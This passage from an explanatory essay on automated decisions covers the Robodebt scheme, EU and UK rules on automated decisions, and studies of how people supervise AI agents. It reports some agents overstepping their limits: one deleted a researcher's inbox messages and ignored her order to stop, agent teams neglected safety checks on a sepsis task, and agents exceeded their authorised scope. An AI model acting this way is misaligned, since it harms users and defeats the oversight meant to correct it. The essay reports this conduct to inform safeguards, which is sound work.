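| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | Not relevant | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | None | A$450 |

The system calculates 13 overpayments of A$450 each, totalling A$5,850. A 10% penalty, which the scheme could add automatically, raises the demand to A$6,435. Daniel owes nothing, and everything he and his employer reported was true.

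Averaging also understates what Daniel earned while he was working, but this doesn't cancel the error, because he received no benefits in those months and the agency has nothing to credit him with. If his employer had reported the dates he actually worked, the system would have spread his pay over only those 13 fortnights and the result would have been right, but employers could give the whole tax year instead.

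Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady pay all year, but many welfare recipients don't have such pay, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Students are especially likely to be affected because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The article describes Professor Peter Whiteford's analysis for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

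The online system also had ordinary software faults. It sometimes deleted income people had declared, or counted the same job twice because it failed to match the employer's name. Fixing those faults would have helped some people, but Daniel would still have received his demand.

### Who had to find the evidence

The agency already compared tax and welfare records before Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't clear up the difference, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. The agency raised a debt only after these steps.

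The government now wanted to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years. Officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, and at that rate the work would have taken 43 years. The government planned to save money by having most people deal with a website instead of an officer. From September 2016, the agency sent 20,000 notices a week.

The agency deliberately gave no phone number in its letters for the division that handled these cases, so that people would respond online. Recipients had to account for pay from as much as five years earlier, although the agency had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their former employers had gone out of business. An officer could have obtained pay records using legal powers that the recipients lacked.

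If someone didn't answer, the system averaged their income and raised a debt. This resembles the refund software that pays unless a clerk objects within ten minutes, except that the person who had to object was the one who would lose money, and they might have moved house since claiming benefits. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the agency could expect most debts to go unchallenged, whether or not they were correct.

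Answering honestly could also produce a debt. If Daniel logged in and confirmed that he had earned A$26,000 that year, the system would average it without warning him. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation.

Removing staff was only part of the problem. In 2015, the agency also ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still relied on tax data if nobody responded. The earlier practice protected people because officers had to find evidence before claiming a debt, which is a stronger requirement than having an officer involved.

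### Who had authorised averaging

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed.

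Cabinet therefore had formal authority over the plan, but its members couldn't learn the plan's most important feature from the proposal. Parliament could have changed the law to allow averaging, but nobody asked it to. This made the allocation of authority illegitimate, regardless of how many debts were correct.

The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal objection had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated him and five officials. It cleared him and three officials, but found that the other two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One of the two, a manager at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had intentionally misled officials in Social Services during work on the Cabinet proposal.

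The other was a deputy secretary at Social Services who had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent investigator of complaints about government. The commission had too little admissible evidence to refer either official for prosecution.

The Ombudsman examined the scheme in early 2017, after newspapers reported many false debts, and concluded that it was operating lawfully. This outside review made the scheme look more trustworthy than it was. The Ombudsman depended on the departments for the legal advice, and they gave an untrue explanation of why the 2014 warning no longer applied.

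Appeals didn't stop the scheme either. A tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases, but its rulings could change only individual decisions, not the authority behind them, and the government kept using averaging for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the agency alert senior officials to tribunal decisions with wider legal significance, and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

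### The end of the scheme and its cost

In November 2019, the government agreed to Federal Court orders in a test case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the recipients. The orders declared her debt invalid because averaged income could not establish that she owed it. The government had just stopped raising debts based only on averaging, and it later cancelled or refunded the debts that relied on averaging.

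The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of almost A$2,000 each. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The court also noted many documented deaths connected to the debts.

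A first settlement in 2021 paid A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents supporting the more serious claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026, the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people had registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

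The two settlements come to about A$660 million, which is the better measure of what the scheme cost taxpayers, although it leaves out the cost of running it. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the settlements plus all the invalid debts, but the government never collected about A$1 billion of those debts, and A$751 million was money it had taken from people and had to return.

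Most people can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments are expected to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026. The company that helped fund the litigation has appealed over the A$35 million the court awarded it, as Caulfield reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026).

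The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain their systems in plain language, and outside experts could examine the rules. A separate body would audit the systems. The government promised to consider both the law and the auditor, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms made or planned since then protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes. Publishing the rules would have helped, since anyone who saw the averaging step could have worked out Daniel's case.

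### The credit score that settled a loan

The Australian government gave Robodebt's software authority without a lawful basis. In the SCHUFA case, the company denied making any decision, although its software largely determined the outcome.

SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, estimates how likely a person is to repay debts by comparing that person with others who have similar characteristics. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a bank refused a loan to a consumer known in the case as OQ. OQ asked the agency how it had calculated the score and wanted some of the data deleted. SCHUFA provided the score and a general outline of its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse and, when it declined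 to act, went to court in Wiesbaden.

The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied to the score. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

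In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered three conditions for an automated decision. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. As for the effect on OQ, the German court had found that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The Court of Justice therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer, continue or end a contract.

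The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If the bank alone counted as the decision-maker, OQ could have asked it for an explanation, but the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made.

This was the court's first ruling on the scope of Article 22, according to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. The court considered what effectively determined the decision rather than who had formal authority to make it, so a company can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an employee nominally approve what a score has already settled.

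The court didn't define how strongly a lender must draw on a score. The same score could therefore count as an automated decision at one bank and only as information at another, and the agency might not know which. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, note that the credit agency must comply with Article 22 when lenders rely heavily on its scores. An agency therefore has a reason to ask banks to confirm that they don't, and banks have little reason to refuse. The court also left it to the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law created a valid exception for scoring.

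A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the company that made the assessment must explain, in a way she could understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

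### Testing whether a person decides

European data protection authorities have issued guidance on when human involvement is enough to take a decision outside Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. Token involvement doesn't count, so a decision is still automated if an employee approves every refusal without opening the file.

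An employee who opens the file and nearly always agrees is harder to judge. Suppose a bank's loan officers refuse 95% of applicants with low scores. They may be following the score, or reading the files and reaching the same conclusion. The bank could find out by hiding the score in a random sample of those files. If the officers then refuse only 60%, the score changes the outcome for at least 35 in every 100 low-scoring applicants. If they still refuse 94%, their judgment is probably independent, although it adds little to the score.

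In *Trustworthy AI*, Slosser, Aasa and Olsen suggest a similar method for public agencies, in which people and software handle the same cases without seeing each other's answers. This takes more work than ordinary sign-off because each case is handled twice, but an agency could use it on a sample. It would also give a court better evidence than a log of approvals.

### Oversight under the AI Act and the UK's new rules

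The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate creditworthiness or help public authorities grant or reclaim essential benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

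The systems must also record events automatically, and the organisations using them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is short for decisions about benefits or loans, since Robodebt reopened payments from five years earlier. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of its main elements and the AI's role in it. Unlike Article 22, it also applies when a human made the final decision.

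The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

A European system like Robodebt might fall outside the AI Act, because the Act is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. But Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated processing of any kind, so a welfare agency that raised debts automatically would probably need a law authorising it to do so, which Robodebt did not have.

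The UK, by contrast, has loosened its general restriction on fully automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to make them, subject to safeguards. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". When judging whether involvement was meaningful, organisations must consider how far profiling determined the result. A British lender can therefore automate most refusals, but it must have someone available to reconsider them.

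### Should the law require human review?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the best-known case against relying on such requirements. Green examined 41 policies and argued that people often can't provide the oversight these policies assume. Reviewers follow bad advice and override good advice, as the experiments with doctors also found. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed software and lets them blame the reviewer when it fails.

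Slosser and colleagues add that when officials decide alone, two people with the same circumstances may get different answers because different officials handle their files. Good software could reduce that unfairness, but requiring an official to review every case might bring some of it back.

The case for human review depends only partly on accuracy. Someone who loses their income may reasonably expect to put their case to a person who can understand it and has to answer for the decision. This is a matter of dignity, and a lower error rate doesn't replace it. Review also lets people raise facts that the software wasn't designed to ask for. Daniel could say, "I lost my job in December", and a competent official would see why the averaged figure was wrong.

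Green's argument is strong against treating human approval as proof that a system is safe, but weaker against a right to be heard, which can be worth having even if reviewers miss many errors. Green doesn't want to remove people from decisions. Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review both before the agency adopted the algorithm. This resembles Laux's principle of justification. If Australia had required this process, the agency would have had to defend averaging in public before sending the letters, at a time when the government's own lawyers had already questioned the method.

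A right to human review on request still has the same weakness as platform appeals, because most people don't use it. The Robodebt pilots suggest that many people would never respond, including some who never got the letter. For decisions that take money away, the law should also specify what happens when someone doesn't respond. Under the older Australian practice, an officer could then ask the employer for the missing records, whereas Robodebt raised a debt against the person.

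## AI agents: what users stop approving as they gain experience

People who use AI agents give them permission to act, sometimes dozens of times an hour, by clicking a button that lets the agent edit a file, send an email or make a payment, whereas the people who received Robodebt letters had never agreed to let software make decisions about them. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale, so most of the evidence on how people supervise them comes from coding.

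### How an agent gets permission

An agent can act only through the accounts and tools that someone connects to it. That person can restrict its access, for instance by letting it read a calendar but not edit it, or cap its spending. Within those limits, the agent may act freely or may have to prompt the user and wait for approval. Users who tire of a prompt can often set a rule that allows every action of that kind, and some products let them turn prompts off altogether.

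By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands there. It must ask before doing anything else, such as connecting to the internet. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), gives an illustrative count from the company's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the limits, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user.

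An instruction is a much weaker safeguard than a technical limit. Yan (2026) recounts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. If her email account had blocked the agent from deleting messages, they would have been safe however the agent handled her instruction.

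### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade agents by the role left to the user. Their running example is a user who wants a report on the economic effects of generative AI.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work | Finds the sources and asks the agent to summarise them |
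| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over at any time | Analyses the data while the agent reads |
| 3 | Consultant | Advises while the agent leads | Comments on the agent's plan and findings |
| 4 | Approver | Answers only when the agent is stuck or needs consent | Supplies a password and confirms the format |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off | Receives the finished report |

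Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unsupervised on a simple task. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to rank the risks of agents that companies build for their own use.

The scheme is easier to apply to a whole task than Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, which they wrote for a single decision. But it grades the role the developer intended for the user, which isn't always the role the user plays. Someone who approves every prompt without reading it counts as an approver but has little more real authority than an observer. Feng and colleagues recognise this danger but leave open how to prevent it.

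The levels also don't specify how much an agent may do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats permission and independence as separate settings. One agent might be allowed to propose refunds of up to $500 but issue none, while another could issue refunds of up to $20 by itself.

### What Claude Code users do with experience

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic analysed interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, including a sample of 500,000. It also analysed 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

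People with fewer than 50 sessions had every agent action approved automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. The rise was steady, with no jump when a new model came out, so Anthropic thinks it came partly from users trusting the agent with more.

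The agent also stopped by itself to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. These questions are useful but can't replace supervision, because an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask.

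The study is limited to one company's models, and Claude itself classified most of the data. Software is also unusually easy to supervise, since a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. The comparison of new and experienced users included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Such enthusiasts may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start, so the averages may overstate how much individual users change.

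### Selective supervision or fading attention

Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that these users grant agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They interrupt 9% of turns. Of all interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, while others happened because the agent was slow or the user already had enough help. If the same share holds for experienced users, they correct the agent in about three turns out of 100.

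Approval rates are another way to compare the two readings. The table draws on Trębacz and colleagues, Yan's experiment with a simulated agent, and later figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| Who reviewed | What they reviewed | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users | Permission prompts | 97% |
| Claude Code users | Plans proposed by the agent | 61% |
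| OpenAI's automated reviewer | Requests to go beyond Codex's limits | About 99% |
| 1,053 paid testers | One planted dangerous command each | 86% |
| 34 people from outside the software industry | Actions outside the assigned task | 40% |

Most requests are probably harmless, and a careful person would approve those, so the 97% approval rate isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get bored, approved an even larger share of the requests it saw.

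The planted commands are much better evidence, because the right answer was always to refuse. The testers refused only 13.6% of them. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline supports the second reading, that attention fades. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also published the result to justify a product change, after finding that its automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

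Users treated plans differently. They rejected 39% of them, so they were clearly reading many of them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a separate analysis of about 400,000 sessions, estimated that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users also discard a lot of the agents' work afterwards. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites research on 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of the code written by agents survived into the final saved versions, although the agents may have replaced some of the rest themselves.

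Independent surveys find both active oversight and careless approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions. About 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents, and 77% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But only 48% said they read prompts carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so respondents were probably less careful than these figures suggest. In the much smaller sample of *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three of 16 people read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts.

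Experienced users seem to keep deciding what the agent should work on, but pay less and less attention to its individual actions. Choosing the work doesn't make up for this loss of attention, because an agent can take a destructive step while carrying out a sensible plan.

Closer attention wouldn't prevent every mistake, since prompts are often hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the files.

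Setting rules in advance doesn't seem to help users either. In Yan's experiment, 35 people chose whether the agent could take each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, freely, only after asking, or never. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the out-of-task actions they were asked about, including a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested. People who had to approve every action did better, but about a third of them still bought the pass. The experiment was a simulation, so nobody spent real money. The 40% in the table includes a harmless phone call to the airport that nearly everyone allowed. Without the call, it falls to 32%.

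Programmers mostly want fewer, better-chosen interruptions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code. *Hedwig* (2026) reports that 11 of 21 experienced users surveyed preferred to hear from the agent at major milestones.

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Judging by the testers, users had already lost most of their effective authority over single actions. The new default also takes away much of their formal authority, unless they change it. That is reasonable for someone who was approving prompts without reading them. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier called automated review "arguably a regression" for someone who reads each prompt carefully, and the company still recommends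 that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### A mandate for a refund agent

The online shop that refunded $80 for a torn coat could use these findings to decide what an agent may do without a clerk. Suppose the shop gets 60 claims a day, averaging $40. It could give the agent the following mandate, which includes the spending limits, escalation procedures and ways to revoke authority that Mateescu lists as signs of legitimate delegation.

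| Term | Setting | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per refund | $100 per order, however many payments the agent makes | The agent pays $8,000 instead of $80, or splits a large refund into small ones |
| Cap per day | $3,000 in total | A fault or a fraud repeats small payments |
| Escalation | A clerk decides claims above either cap, claims with conflicting evidence and any claim the agent would refuse | A customer loses money without a person considering her case |
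| Log | The payment system records the claim, evidence, amount, software version and any clerk who approved it | Nobody can establish later who or what decided, and why |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or at once if the model, its instructions or its tools change | The authority outlasts the evidence for it |
| Revocation | Any manager on duty can cut off the agent's access to payments | The agent goes wrong and nobody can stop it |

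With only the cap per refund, an agent caught in a loop could pay $100 every two seconds and lose $180,000 in an hour. The daily cap limits the loss to $3,000, but after a big sale it will also make some honest customers wait for a clerk.

Neither spending cap protects a customer whose $80 claim is wrongly refused, because the refusal saves the shop the $80 she loses. The agent may therefore pay claims but not refuse them. If four claims a day exceed $100 and another six are doubtful, a clerk reviews ten, few enough to read properly. The shop should add one or two randomly chosen ordinary claims, so that the clerk remembers what they look like and the shop can estimate how often the agent is wrong.

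The caps and the log belong in the payment system, where the agent can't change them. Managers should also be able to withdraw the agent's access there, so that stopping it doesn't depend on its obeying an instruction. Withdrawing access should also cancel payments still waiting to go out, as with a trading firm's kill function. The shop needs enough clerks to handle 60 claims a day at short notice, or its managers will hesitate to cut the agent off.

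The expiry rule resembles the "autonomy certificates" that Feng and colleagues propose. An outside body would issue each certificate for one version of an agent in one setting, and a change to either could invalidate it. A shop that rents its model would need a contract that requires advance notice of updates.

### What would justify a higher cap

After two months without trouble, the shop's owner wants to raise the agent's cap per refund to $200. The agent's record on claims under $100 is weak evidence of how it would handle larger ones, because expensive goods lead to different disputes and attract more determined fraudsters. The shop could get better evidence by having the agent record a decision on each claim between $100 and $200 while a clerk, who can't see the agent's decision, makes the actual one. This delays the transfer of authority until the shop has evidence to base it on, much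 as Utah's first stage was meant to do.

The shop should also ask these customers to return the goods and then examine them, because the agent and the clerk see the same photograph and their agreement isn't enough. Even if the agent would have paid no false claims in a sample of 300, the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as 1%. With an average claim of $150, those mistakes would cost at most $1.50 per claim, so the higher cap would save money if a clerk's review costs $5. Collecting 300 claims would take 75 days at four such claims a day. The mandate has only about 30 days left, so the shop would have to renew it at the old cap while the test runs.

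The owner can limit the risk further by leaving the daily cap at $3,000, so the most she can lose in a day stays the same. She should also check whether customers have learned the cap on individual claims. If claims between $95 and $100 have tripled since the agent started, some people are probably claiming the most they can get without questions, and raising that cap would give them more.

All this evidence concerns whether the agent judges claims well, but the owner also needs to know what it does when its mandate keeps it from finishing a task. She could test this with an invented customer who demands $140, more than the cap allows, and threatens a terrible review. Two payments of $70 would end the argument. The payment system would block the second one, but an agent that tries it shouldn't get a higher cap. She can also check the log of blocked payments for similar attempts with real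 customers.

### When safety is nobody's job

A busy shop might use several agents, one to read the photograph, another to check the order and a third to make the payment. Heavy users of coding agents already work this way. According to Cursor, which makes a coding tool, 81% of its power users ran subagents (helpers that carry out part of a task) on 29 June 2026, compared with 15% of users in the middle band.

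In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that behave safely alone also do so in a team. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching the required 27 would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose which to give up.

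Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, so a good result on one task did not reliably predict a good result on the other.

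Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help because others are present. Team members less often tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients or tried to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap of 24 points across all five models. The explanation is plausible but not certain. Another AI model labelled the behaviours knowing how each run had ended, which might have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the link was clear for only one model.

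Having agents review each other's code, even with instructions to look for safety problems, didn't close the gap, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped only some models on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with the power to change anyone's work, and to have the manager agent write down the safety requirements at the start. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 32 points over an ordinary team, slightly more than using a single agent did.

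The researchers tested only Anthropic's models, on tasks designed to force a conflict. Caution also raises scores on their measure, since a program that treated everyone would catch every case, at a cost of $4,000 per patient. Still, the remedy would be easy for the shop to try. It could assign one agent to review the whole claim and let that agent hold any payment. A named person would still have to be responsible for the result.

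### Competence and staying within a mandate

Srinivasan and colleagues cite research documenting that AI agents exceeded their authorised scope during evaluations in 2026. A more capable agent isn't necessarily less likely to do this, because it can find more ways to finish a task, including some that its user would have refused. Anthropic's engineers call an agent "overeager" if it understands the goal and is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve.

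The trust conditions in the earlier cases mostly concerned competence, such as how many cancers the software found or how often doctors agreed with a renewal. Those results come mainly from cases where doing the job well also meant obeying the limits. An agent's mandate needs a separate condition covering how the agent behaves when the two conflict.

Such conflicts may be rare, which makes a long record less reassuring than it looks. Suppose the refund agent has handled 10,000 claims correctly, and in 40 of them it could have satisfied the customer only by exceeding its authority. If it escalated all 40, the shop can be 95% confident only that the agent would overstep in fewer than about 7% of such cases. The other 9,960 claims don't improve that figure. The shop can create more conflicts in tests, but the results count only if the agent behaves the same way with real customers.

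The shop needs less of this evidence when technical limits constrain the agent. If the payment system blocks everything over $100, the owner doesn't have to trust the agent to respect the cap. But Salerno and colleagues stress that what an agent is technically allowed to do differs from what its user intended. An agent with permission to read customers' order histories could look through all of them to settle one claim about a coat. It could also promise a customer a free replacement in a chat message, which the payment system wouldn't block. Before the shop lets an agent talk to customers unsupervised, it needs evidence that the agent keeps to its task even when no technical limit forces it to.
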